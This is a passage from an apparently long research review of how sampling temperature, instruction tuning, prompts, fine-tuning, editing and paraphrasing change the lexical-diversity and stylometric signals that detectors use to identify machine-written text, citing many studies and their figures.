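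A fixed top-p could explain part of the difference. Shan and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 in their main experiment and kept top-p constant in the temperature test. In the earlier example with 10,000 unlikely words, a top-p of 0.9 would exclude all of them at any temperature up to 1. The base model's results show a similar effect. At T = 1, its MTLD was 121 without a limit and 70 with a top-p of 0.9.

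But even 70 is two and a half times the 28 that the base model reached at T = 0.5 without any limit. Adding the same limit at T = 0.5 should lower that value or leave it unchanged, so temperature should still strongly affect a base model with a fixed top-p. Top-p also can't explain the results of Martínez and colleagues, who found that changing it made almost no difference.

#### Whether tuning narrows the choices

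The most likely explanation is that instruction tuning leaves the model with fewer plausible words to choose from. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with what they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H)

where H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, in natural-logarithm units, as it writes. B is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 2.5. For 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, it is 1.1.

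Temperature has much less effect in the second case. Raising T from 0.5 to 1.3 lowers the chance of the most probable word from 0.78 to 0.54 in the first case, but only from almost 1 to 0.95 in the second.

Yang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of a text, for example from 12 to 1.2. Because they compared two versions of the same model, differences in size or architecture can't explain the result.

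They also tested directly whether tuning makes a model less sensitive to sampling settings. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which presents the same analysis, reports that performance typically varies by less than 10% for tuned models and by up to 31% for base models. These figures measure performance on science and mathematics questions, and a model can give the same answer in different words, so the results support the explanation but don't establish that it applies to vocabulary.

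*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a narrower study of how models pick a number, supports the same conclusion. Tuning reduced the entropy of the answers in every pair of base and tuned models, and some tuned models always gave the same number. Temperature can't make a model's choices more varied if one option already has practically all the probability.

Narrower choices would also help explain why the ChatGPT models kept producing valid text at higher temperatures than the base model did. Suppose tuning cuts the combined probability of the 10,000 unlikely words in the earlier example from 10% to 0.1%. Their share would then be 0.4% at T = 1.1 but 9% at T = 1.4, close to the untuned model's 10% at T = 1. Tuning would therefore raise the temperature at which the text breaks down, but the text would still break down. The real models differ in many other ways, including size, so this calculation only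 shows that the explanation is plausible.

#### Evidence that tuned models still react

Some results seem to contradict this account. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), the vocabulary diversity of Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned model that Shan and colleagues tested, rose steeply with temperature. Across eight categories of task, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 at T = 0 and from 0.57 to 0.77 at T = 1. The vocabulary diversity of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B also rose in every category.

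However, the study appears to have measured diversity across repeated answers to the same prompt, not within each answer. Suppose a model gives the same 100-word answer ten times, and the answer contains 65 types. Each copy has a TTR of 0.65, but the ten copies together have 65 types in 1,000 tokens, a TTR of 0.065. At a higher temperature the answers would differ from each other, and the pooled TTR would rise sharply even if each answer still had a TTR of 0.65.

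*The Alignment Tax* (2026) also compares repeated answers, grouping those with similar wording. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model answered 200 questions ten times each, and the average number of groups per question fell from 3.58 at T = 1.0 to 2.96 at T = 0.7. The researchers conclude that the model causes the sameness and that changing the sampling method can't undo it. But all the alternatives they tried restricted the model's choices more than their baseline did, so the experiment could hardly have shown that a different method would make the answers more varied.

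In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), Mistral, Llama and Qwen models gave more varied word associations as the temperature rose, but the size of the increase differed between models. A single figure for the effect of temperature on tuned models would therefore be misleading.

Temperature can thus clearly affect a collection of answers while barely changing the lexical diversity of any one of them. A researcher who pools many answers to the same prompt could mistake a low temperature for a poor vocabulary.

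None of these studies measured lexical diversity within single texts by the base and tuned versions of one model across the same temperatures. Milička and colleagues came close, but their collection includes its two base models only at T = 1. The older one, OpenAI's davinci-002, tended to repeat the same sentence at T = 0. Most of the tuned models produced at least partly coherent English at both temperatures, which again suggests that tuned models depend less on temperature. Running both versions of Llama 3.1 at several temperatures, with and without top-p at 0.9, would separate the effect of tuning from that of top-p.

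## What prompts, personas and fine-tuning do to the signals

A user can change a model's style by describing the desired style in the prompt or by including sample texts. Fine-tuning trains the model on more writing of that kind. Descriptions usually change the signals least and fine-tuning most, although fine-tuning made some models easier to detect in one study of social media replies. The main experiments use models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow descriptions and samples more closely.

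### Personas

A persona is an instruction to write as a particular kind of person. In 2024, Martínez and colleagues compared eleven roles in ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4: a default with no persona and ten personas. Eight of the personas were young, elderly, affluent or lower-class men and women. The other two were a five-year-old child and an erudite person "who uses a rich vocabulary".

The child persona lowered lexical diversity on all four measures in the study (root TTR, Maas, MATTR and MTLD). This effect appeared in Llama 3 8B but not in Mistral 7B. The persona's sex, social class and, among adults, age made little difference. That doesn't necessarily make the imitations unrealistic, since Kendro and colleagues found that more educated people did not write with a more diverse vocabulary either.

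The erudite persona raised diversity as measured by root TTR and Maas but hardly changed MATTR or MTLD. This is probably because Martínez and colleagues pooled all the texts in a category before calculating root TTR and Maas, but calculated MATTR and MTLD for each text separately. With no persona, for example, ChatGPT-3.5's 126 essays on topics from an English proficiency test contained 52,778 words and 4,551 types, so their pooled root TTR was 4,551 / √52,778, or 19.8.

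Suppose the erudite persona replaces five ordinary words in each essay with five rare ones that appear in no other essay. If each of these words occurs only once in its essay, the essay has as many types as before, and its MATTR and MTLD stay the same. But the pool of essays gains up to 126 × 5 = 630 types, which would raise its root TTR to 22.6. MATTR and MTLD don't account for how rare a word is, so a teacher could notice the ornate words in a single essay and still find an ordinary diversity score.

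Personas based on real people did little to make text look human. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They gave each model a description of a user's interests and writing style, which GPT-4o had compiled from the user's earlier replies. A neural classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones about as accurately with the description as without it, and slightly more accurately for some models.

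### Six kinds of prompt

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* has the largest comparison of prompts. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts, split equally among scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven models, with 14 to 123 billion parameters, wrote a counterpart to each text under each of six prompts, producing 504,000 machine texts. The researchers removed headings, bullet points and stock phrases such as "Certainly!" so that detectors would have to rely on the wording.

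They then trained two neural detectors, one based on RoBERTa and one on the similar model DeBERTa, separately for each combination of prompt, generator and kind of text. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on news articles by Llama 3.3 70B when the training and test texts came from the same prompt.

| Prompt | DeBERTa detector | RoBERTa detector |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the news and desired length | 99.9% | 99.0% |
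| The same, with "let's think step by step" | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Step-by-step instructions built around a human article | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| One human article and a request to copy its style | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Three human articles as examples | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Repeated self-revision to sound more human | 100% | 99.7% |

Including three sample articles in the prompt made Llama's news much harder to tell from human news. Even detectors trained on this kind of text were wrong about one time in five. Asking the model to criticise its own article and make it sound more human had no such effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B, however, the prompt with sample articles left both detectors more than 99.8% accurate.

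The researchers also tested each detector on text the same generator wrote under the other prompts. Across all models and kinds of text, accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training or the test texts came from the prompt with three samples. Switching between the other prompts had only minor effects.

### Which features explain the loss of accuracy

To explain these losses, the researchers measured 80 linguistic features and calculated how far each one shifted between training and test:

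shift = (human − machine, training texts) − (human − machine, test texts)

Suppose human reviews average five short sentences, while machine reviews average three under the training prompt and one under the test prompt. The gaps are 2 and 4, so the shift is −2. The researchers then calculated the absolute value of the correlation between the shifts and the detectors' accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table gives the strongest correlation for each detector and the values for MATTR.

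| What changed between training and test | DeBERTa detector | RoBERTa detector | MATTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | passive voice, 0.11 | present tense, 0.12 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Generator | past tense, 0.42 | the pronoun "it", 0.39 | 0.31–0.33 |
| Kind of text | passive voice, 0.30 | passive voice, 0.29 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.12 means the shift accounts for only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. After a strict correction for testing 80 features at once, only two remained significant for the DeBERTa detector when the prompt changed, and three for the RoBERTa detector. The five were the rates of numerals, passives, present-tense verbs, "we" and "our".

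The correlations were much stronger for some individual combinations of generator and text type. For Llama's product reviews, the number of sentences with ten words or fewer had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy. But each of these figures is the strongest correlation among 80 features, calculated from only 36 pairs of training and test prompts. The strongest correlation among 80 unrelated features would typically reach about 0.4 by chance, even if the pairs were independent and no feature mattered. The pairs come from only six prompts, so they aren't independent, and chance could produce even higher values.

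The method could also miss features that matter, because the shift is signed. A feature that shifts by +2 from one prompt to another shifts by −2 in the reverse direction. If accuracy falls equally in both directions, the correlation is zero, even if the feature caused the whole fall. The results for the prompt with three samples come close to this pattern, since accuracy fell whether that prompt supplied the training texts or the test texts. The low correlation for MATTR is therefore weak evidence that prompts leave lexical diversity unchanged.

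### Imitating everyday writers

Sample texts can also come from a single person. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could imitate 400 ordinary writers of news, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. For each writer, they gave six models a summary of one of the writer's texts and five other samples of the person's writing. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

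The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attribution is the share of texts whose right author was among an attribution program's top five guesses from 50 to 150 candidates. The last two columns show the share of imitations that GPTZero classified as human.

| Kind of text | Attribution, human originals | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Classified as human, no samples | Classified as human, five samples |
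|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 28.9% | 59.6% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Reddit | 89.7% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 19.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Samples brought the imitations closer to their targets, but informal writing remained hard to imitate. The high attribution scores for news are weak evidence of stylistic imitation, because they were almost as high without any samples. Journalists tend to cover distinct subjects, and the summary revealed the subject. Wang and colleagues also measured each text's distance from its author's usual style, using counts of vocabulary, grammar and structural features. Samples reduced the imitations' distance, but the human originals were still closer.

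Most imitations still failed to pass as human. GPTZero classified at least 99% of the human originals as human, but only 17% of GPT-4o's emails and fewer than 1% of its other imitations. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero works best on OpenAI's models, so the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini may not reflect a difference in style. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results very little.

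Pagan and colleagues also found that adding ten of a user's earlier replies to the prompt lowered their classifier's accuracy by about 2% to 6%, and that adding earlier posts relevant to the conversation lowered it by a further 2% to 10%. The replies that looked most human were less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written.

### Fine-tuning on a community's writing

Fine-tuning can remove many of the differences that prompts leave in place. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on up to 2,000 tweets about random topics, then had them write tweets about controversial ones such as Brexit and abortion. They compared the results with 11,000 human tweets.

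The table compares GPT-4o's tweets with the human ones. Each value is the share of human–machine pairs in which the machine tweet scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Values range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. A value of 0.92 corresponds to an AUC of 0.96.

| Feature | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
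| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Ratio of capital to lower-case letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

After fine-tuning, most of the differences almost disappeared. The models went from using too many hashtags to using too few, perhaps because the random tweets used for training contained fewer than tweets about political campaigns. Before fine-tuning, the models' tweets also tended to have a lower TTR than people's tweets, but they were longer, so this is weak evidence of a poorer vocabulary.

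Dawkins and colleagues also trained a separate RoBERTa detector on each generator's output. Accuracy was 99.9% on ordinary GPT-4o tweets, 86.7% when the prompt to the ordinary model included a human tweet and asked for variations on it, and 71.6% on tweets from the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning therefore lowered accuracy more than putting a human tweet in the prompt did, even though the fine-tuned model had no human tweet to rephrase. A detector trained only on ordinary GPT-4o tweets did little better than guessing on tweets from the fine-tuned version.

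In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. The different starting points could explain much of the difference. Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with ordinary ones under the same simple prompt, while Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning to prompts that already contained a persona, samples and earlier posts. Those prompts had already produced some of the possible improvement.

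In Pagan and colleagues' data, fine-tuning tended to make instruction-tuned models harder to detect, and the models it made easier to detect were mostly base models. This is likely because fine-tuning on human writing removes some of the assistant style, which base models never had.

### Fine-tuning on literary authors

The contrast between prompting and fine-tuning was even larger for literary prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 20 sample excerpts by each author, a description of their style and an outline of the content. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

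Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither a style description nor 20 samples kept these detectors from flagging most of the prompted excerpts. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so Pangram's 3% is a single text, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%, which is still far below 97%.

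Readers' judgements changed in the same direction. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes strongly preferred human imitations to those from prompted models. After fine-tuning, they chose the model's excerpt over a human one about 74% of the time for closeness to the author's style and 58% of the time for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

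Among the prompted excerpts, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detector score and a low preference among expert readers. Among the fine-tuned excerpts, it accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes such habits instead of hiding them. That is plausible, but only one fine-tuned excerpt was flagged, which left little variation in detector scores for clichés to explain.

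### Signals that survive

Samples and fine-tuning most readily change conspicuous habits, such as emojis, hashtags and the length of a post, but less visible habits can remain. In the versions of Pagan and colleagues' replies that were hardest to detect, average word length became the most important counted feature on all three platforms, and toxic language remained informative. A feature can rise in the ranking just because others have become less useful, so this result doesn't show that the difference in word length grew.

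TTR became the second most important feature on Bluesky. But word count was also among the top three, so TTR may mostly have reflected the length of the replies.

In a study of Russian diaries, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya found that word combinations can reveal machine authorship when the rates of single words no longer do. They had four models imitate the diaries of the writer Mikhail Prishvin from two sample entries. They also fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B on three sets of diaries: Prishvin's, a mixture by 20 authors, and work diaries by more than 100 people. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that in this case trained fewer than 1% of the parameters.

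Classic Delta separated the real diaries from the prompted imitations but not from the LoRA versions. Delta based on three-word sequences still separated the real diaries from the machine text. The researchers suggest that models have trouble reproducing Russian connecting phrases such as "о том, что" ("about the fact that").

Detection also depended on the kind of fine-tuning. The researchers trained another version of Mistral to prefer Prishvin's entries to those of other diarists, and even classic Delta easily recognised its output. A neural classifier trained on 1,000 texts did worse than classic Delta, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.28. But the classifier had to identify the method behind each text, and many of its mistakes were between prompted imitations and LoRA text.

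The advantage of three-word sequences may not last. Much of the text in the LoRA diaries was nonsense, including sentences that did not follow from one another, and incoherent writing produces unusual word sequences. A stronger model fine-tuned on the same training diaries might reproduce the connecting phrases as well as the single words.

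## What editing and paraphrasing do to the signals

Many texts have both a human and a machine author. A model may edit a person's essay, a person may revise a model's draft, or software may paraphrase machine text to disguise it. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change text the user had supplied. Signals based on counts detect such texts poorly. At a false positive rate of 1%, Shan and colleagues' 14 features identified 80.1% of fully generated texts but only 17.5% of human texts that a model had edited.

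### Edit ratio

Shan and colleagues use the edit ratio to measure how much of a text an editor has changed. This is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the edited version, divided by the number of words in the longer version. For example, turning "The results were very good" into "The results were excellent" takes two changes, replacing "very" with "excellent" and deleting "good". The longer version has five words, so the edit ratio is 2/5, or 40%.

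A high edit ratio doesn't always mean a change in style. Swapping the sentences in "Ann left. Bob stayed." takes four changes in a four-word text, a ratio of 100%, but leaves TTR and word entropy unchanged. Deleting 180 words from a 300-word essay gives a ratio of 60%, even if the editor leaves the rest untouched.

### When a model edits human text

Shan and colleagues took 1,000 human texts from their five genres and had Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B edit each one under 31 prompts, such as "Paraphrase this" and "Make the main idea clearer". They ran each prompt with target edit ratios of 30%, 50% and 70%. After setting aside 20 of the originals to train classifiers, they had 273,420 edited texts to analyse. The models often changed more than requested. The target was 30% for a third of the edits, but only 12% of the edited texts had an edit ratio below 40%.

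TTR rose slightly after editing (d = 0.24) and word entropy fell slightly (d = −0.28), whereas fully generated text is higher than human text on both. The d values are paired, so if the changes follow a bell curve, editing raised TTR in about 59% of the texts and lowered it in the other 41%.

The effect depended on the type of edit. The table gives paired d for TTR, entropy and word count.

| Type of edit | TTR | Word entropy | Word count |
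|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adding detail | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Tone | 0.49 | 0.12 | −0.27 |
| Structure | 0.49 | −0.06 | −0.38 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.62 | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Fluency | 0.64 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| Clarity | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Concision | 0.80 | −0.61 | −0.70 |

Correcting grammar lowered TTR, probably because each misspelling had counted as an extra type. The corrections may also have added commas, which lower TTR too.

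Most of the other edits shortened the text, and TTR generally rose most where word count fell most. With the Heaps' law constants used earlier, cutting an essay from 250 words to 200 raises its TTR from 0.56 to 0.59 even if the editor's vocabulary is no richer than the author's. The shorter length therefore probably explains some of the rise after editing. But TTR also rose very slightly after edits that added detail, even though they made texts longer, which should have lowered it. The added passages must therefore have brought in many new words.

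Shortening could also explain why entropy fell, since shorter texts tend to have lower entropy. Shan and colleagues argue that editing leaves a different kind of trace from generation, partly because editing lowered entropy while generation raises it. But GPT-OSS 120B kept word count almost constant (d = 0.02), and its edits raised entropy (d = 0.44). The reported difference between editing and generation may be largely due to the other two models shortening the texts.

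Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. Weighting each row of the table by its number of prompts gives an average d of 0.49 for TTR and −0.03 for entropy, but the reported overall values are 0.24 and −0.28. An overall d need not exactly equal the weighted average of the rows, but gaps this large are hard to explain.

The conflict is much worse for lexical density, the share of words that carry content. The main text gives a d of −3.10 and calls this the dominant effect of editing. The appendix gives values between −0.01 and 0.45 for the eight types of edit, and between −0.56 and 1.04 for the five genres. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its claim about lexical density is no basis for judging whether a model edited a text.

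#### Larger changes in personal stories

Newer models changed vocabulary much more in a study of personal stories. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. The prompts asked the models to improve the story, rewrite it, or improve it while keeping the author's voice.

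The table shows some of the changes under the plain request to improve the story, averaged over the three models.

| Feature | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| MTLD | +53% | 1.59 |
| Yule's K (lower means less repetition) | −20% | −0.91 |
| Average word length | +8.5% | 1.50 |
| Share of function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Commas | +67% | 1.40 |
| Average sentence length | +7% | 0.33 |

These values of d are unpaired, so they show how much the original and edited groups overlap. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 1.59 means that MTLD alone separates the two groups with an AUC of about 0.87. Shortening probably doesn't explain the difference, because MTLD depends much less on text length than TTR does.

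Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the rise in MTLD to 35%. Asking them only to "rewrite" the text changed the 13 features in the study about as much as asking them to improve it. The average size of the effect on those features was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini.

Van Nuenen may have found larger effects than Shan and colleagues because the models were newer, the prompts set no target for the amount of change, and informal stories leave more room for polishing than encyclopedia articles or scientific abstracts. Van Nuenen's results also favour the small positive values for lexical density in Shan and colleagues' appendix, because a smaller share of function words means a larger share of content words.

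The rise in MTLD makes a single text harder to judge. Recent assistants tend to use a more diverse vocabulary than people do, and these models also made the vocabulary of human stories more diverse. A high diversity score could therefore come from a story that a model invented or from a true account that its author asked a model to improve.

### What EditLens detects that the counts miss

EditLens is a detector that estimates how much a model has edited a text. It is a language model that takes the text itself as input rather than a list of counts. To train it, Thai and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit human reviews, stories, news and educational articles, using 303 prompts. They then measured the distance between each original and its edited version, mainly by comparing numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. EditLens learned to predict that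 distance from the edited version alone, giving a score from 0 for untouched human text to 1 for fully generated text.

On Thai and colleagues' test data, EditLens sorted texts into human, edited and generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram. Its macro F1 fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails and to 0.850 on text from Llama 3.3, neither of which was in its training data. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram, so they have a commercial interest in detection. Shan and colleagues, who work elsewhere, also found that EditLens could recognise edited text. They compared a smaller version of it with their own 14 features. The table gives the AUC for each pair of text types.

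| Texts to separate | 14 counted features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, EditLens detected 76.0% of the edited texts, more than four times as many as the counts. Adding the counts to EditLens made it slightly worse at separating human from edited text, but the counts helped separate edited from generated text, perhaps because an edited web page keeps some of the length and layout of the original.

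The comparison probably favours EditLens somewhat. Shan and colleagues took their editing prompts from the EditLens test set, so the edits resembled the kind EditLens was built for. Their own classifier was also trained and tested on edited versions of only 20 original texts, which gave it little variety to learn from.

EditLens may have an advantage because it can use particular words and their context. In Shan and colleagues' data, "notably" appeared 27 times as often in the edited texts as in the human texts, "consequently" 21 times as often, and "hence" only about a sixth as often. None of the 14 features records which words a text uses. If an editor replaces "so" with "consequently" and neither word appears elsewhere in the text, TTR and entropy do not change. Shan and colleagues did not test whether EditLens relies on these words.

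#### Light edits and heavy edits

The next table shows how often three methods flagged the edited texts. "Generation classifier" is the counting classifier trained on human and generated text, and "editing classifier" is the one trained on human and edited text.

| Edit ratio | Texts | Generation classifier | Editing classifier | EditLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 6,416 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 46.8% |
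| 20–40% | 25,789 | 17.3% | 80.5% | 88.0% |
| 40–60% | 96,223 | 26.9% | 87.0% | 96.1% |
| 60–80% | 141,718 | 32.4% | 89.2% | 98.9% |
| Over 80% | 3,274 | 26.5% | 81.3% | 97.5% |

The generation classifier missed most edited texts, even those with more than 60% of the words changed. A teacher using such a tool would therefore seldom catch students who write an essay and have a model rework it.

The editing classifier flags more of the lightest edits than EditLens only because its threshold is so low. Its accuracy was 72.5% on the test set, which had equal numbers of human and edited texts. If it caught about 87% of the edited texts there, as it did in the full collection, it wrongly flagged about 42% of the human texts. The same calculation gives about 9% for EditLens. The editing classifier is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to flag a lightly edited text as an untouched one, while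 EditLens is about five times as likely.

Even EditLens often misses proofreading. In a three-way test with human, edited and generated text, it classed as human 42% of the texts that had been edited only for grammar. Thai and colleagues found the same order of severity when they applied nine standard commands in Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. A school that permits proofreading might welcome this, because it would have little use for a tool that flagged every minor correction.

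### When a person edits machine text

Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) tested 33 versions of existing detectors in *Beemo* and concluded that expert editing of machine text evades them. They had 25 experienced editors revise 2,187 responses from ten open models. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each response, but the editors changed 70% on average, and some said rewriting whole sections worked better than correcting them piece by piece. The editors removed repetition, odd openings and needlessly complicated passives.

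When Thai and colleagues ran EditLens on the Beemo texts, its score fell after human revision in 88.9% of cases, by an average of 0.33. The change varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so some revised texts must still have scored close to the originals.

These results are only indirect evidence about counted signals, because the Beemo detectors mostly use word probabilities or take the text itself as input. The original responses also came from models that are several generations old, such as Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. Newer models' text may have fewer obvious faults for editors to remove, and its remaining habits may be harder to notice.

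Professional writers often correct faults that a simple count would miss. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired writers to edit machine-written paragraphs and found that the writers agreed on seven categories of fault, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Replacing a cliché with a fresher phrase may greatly improve a sentence but barely change its type-token ratio.

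Ordinary writers seem to remove less of a model's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. OpenAI's o4-mini had written each draft from details the participant supplied. The participants also wrote other texts without help, and the researchers used a neural model of writing style to compare all the texts.

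Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards each participant's own style, but the edited drafts were still 1.43 standard deviations closer to machine text than to the participant's unaided writing. They were also more like each other than the unaided texts were. Participants nevertheless rated the edited drafts and their unaided texts as equally representative of their style. A person may therefore sincerely believe that a text is in their own voice when its measured style is closer to machine text.

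The participants had to spend at least two minutes on each draft, while the Beemo editors were experienced and rewrote most of each text. That could explain why the participants left clear traces of the model and the Beemo editors' texts often went undetected, though the two studies also used different models and measurements.

#### Writers who expect a detector

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested whether a warning about detection changes how people write with AI. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. They typically spent almost two minutes longer on each piece than the other nine and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. But TTR, sentence-length variation and the rates of contractions and first-person pronouns overlapped heavily between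 the two groups.

This is weak evidence of how human editing affects the counts, because most people in both groups hardly edited. Tabach scored each submission's overlap with the chatbot's replies, where 1 means an exact copy. The median was 0.95 for the warned writers and 0.98 for the others. With so few writers, the study could also have missed a real difference in the counts.

Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which text a human had written. The judges chose the warned writer's text in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something the measured features do not capture.

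A simpler explanation is that some of the warned writers' texts were human. One of those writers never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, the overall figure falls to 52.1%, which by a rough calculation is within the range that guessing would produce. The comparisons also involved only 41 texts, so they provide less evidence than 1,999 independent comparisons would.

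### When software paraphrases machine text

Paraphrasing by another model seems to disguise machine text less well than expert editing does. Artemova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B revise the Beemo responses, prompting them for more natural or human-like text. Detectors were unlikely to classify the revised text as human-written.

On average, GPT-4o changed 60% of each response, the experts 70% and Llama 80%, so the amount of change doesn't explain why the experts did better. A model can replace most of the words in a text and still write the new version in a machine style. EditLens scores fit this explanation. In Thai and colleagues' tests, one round of model editing raised the score of human text by an average of 0.38 but lowered the score of machine text by only 0.05.

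Paraphrasing can still affect TTR, partly by changing the length of the text. The original Beemo responses averaged 216 tokens, compared with 184 after expert editing, 102 after Llama's revisions and 94 after GPT-4o's. By the Heaps' law formula used earlier, this shortening alone would raise TTR by about 3% for the experts, 16% for Llama and 18% for GPT-4o. A researcher who compared plain TTR before and after revision could conclude that the models had enriched the vocabulary when they had mainly shortened the text.

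Text length may also explain why some classifiers appear to withstand paraphrasing. In *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling*, Tasnim and Khondoker (2026) combined stylistic features with numerical representations of meaning, and word count was the most important feature. Their classifier was right 81% of the time on balanced data, and its F1 fell by only 2.52% after paraphrasing.

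A paraphrasing program that replaces words roughly one for one could change almost all of the vocabulary without changing the word count. The small loss of F1 is therefore weak evidence that vocabulary signals survive paraphrasing. A program that halved the length of each text, as GPT-4o did in Beemo, might affect the same classifier much more.

It is also unclear whether paraphrasing makes the vocabulary of machine text more or less diverse. Shan and colleagues found that paraphrasing usually raised the TTR of human text, but machine text often has a varied vocabulary already, so paraphrasing may add little. Measuring MATTR in the same machine texts before and after paraphrasing would separate a change in vocabulary from a change in length.

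### Texts with more than one author

Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In one, a person writes some passages and a model writes others, so each word has a clear author. In the other, a model rewrites a person's sentences, so the ideas and the wording come from different sources and it no longer makes sense to ask who wrote each word.

When the human and machine passages are separate, a score for the whole text can hide the machine-written part. In the essays that Kendro and colleagues collected, human texts had an average MATTR of 0.77 and machine texts 0.86. An essay that is half human and half machine text would score about 0.815, ignoring the few windows that cross the boundary. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 12% of wholly human essays would score higher. Scoring each paragraph separately could reveal the difference, but those scores are much noisier.

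*MixDetect* (2026) estimates the degree of AI editing for each word, combines these estimates into the scope and intensity of the editing, and multiplies the two to get its overall magnitude. Editing that affects 80% of a text at an intensity of 0.2 has a magnitude of 0.16, as does editing that affects 20% at an intensity of 0.8. A single score for the whole document would therefore not distinguish light proofreading throughout from one heavily rewritten paragraph.

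The magnitude rose when AI edited the text further, fell when people edited machine text, and hardly changed when people edited human text. Ordinary revision by a friend or teacher should therefore not make a text look AI-edited by this measure.

A single score still can't show who wrote the first draft, since a heavily edited human essay and a machine essay revised by a person could receive the same one. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) tries to tell the original writer from the editor by treating the text's logical organisation as evidence of who created it, and the style of its clauses and other short units as evidence of who edited it. The method identified combinations of creator and editor better than 12 other methods did, with few false alarms. It depends on the editor leaving the organisation mostly intact, which is more likely when the editor is asked to fix the grammar than to restructure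 the argument.

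## From a score to a judgement about one text

A classifier can have a fairly good F1 score while wrongly labelling most human-written texts as machine-written. Pudasaini and colleagues examined the errors that a random forest, their best classifier for the COLING benchmark, made on 10,000 test texts.

| | Flagged as machine-written | Cleared as human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 6,141 | 139 |
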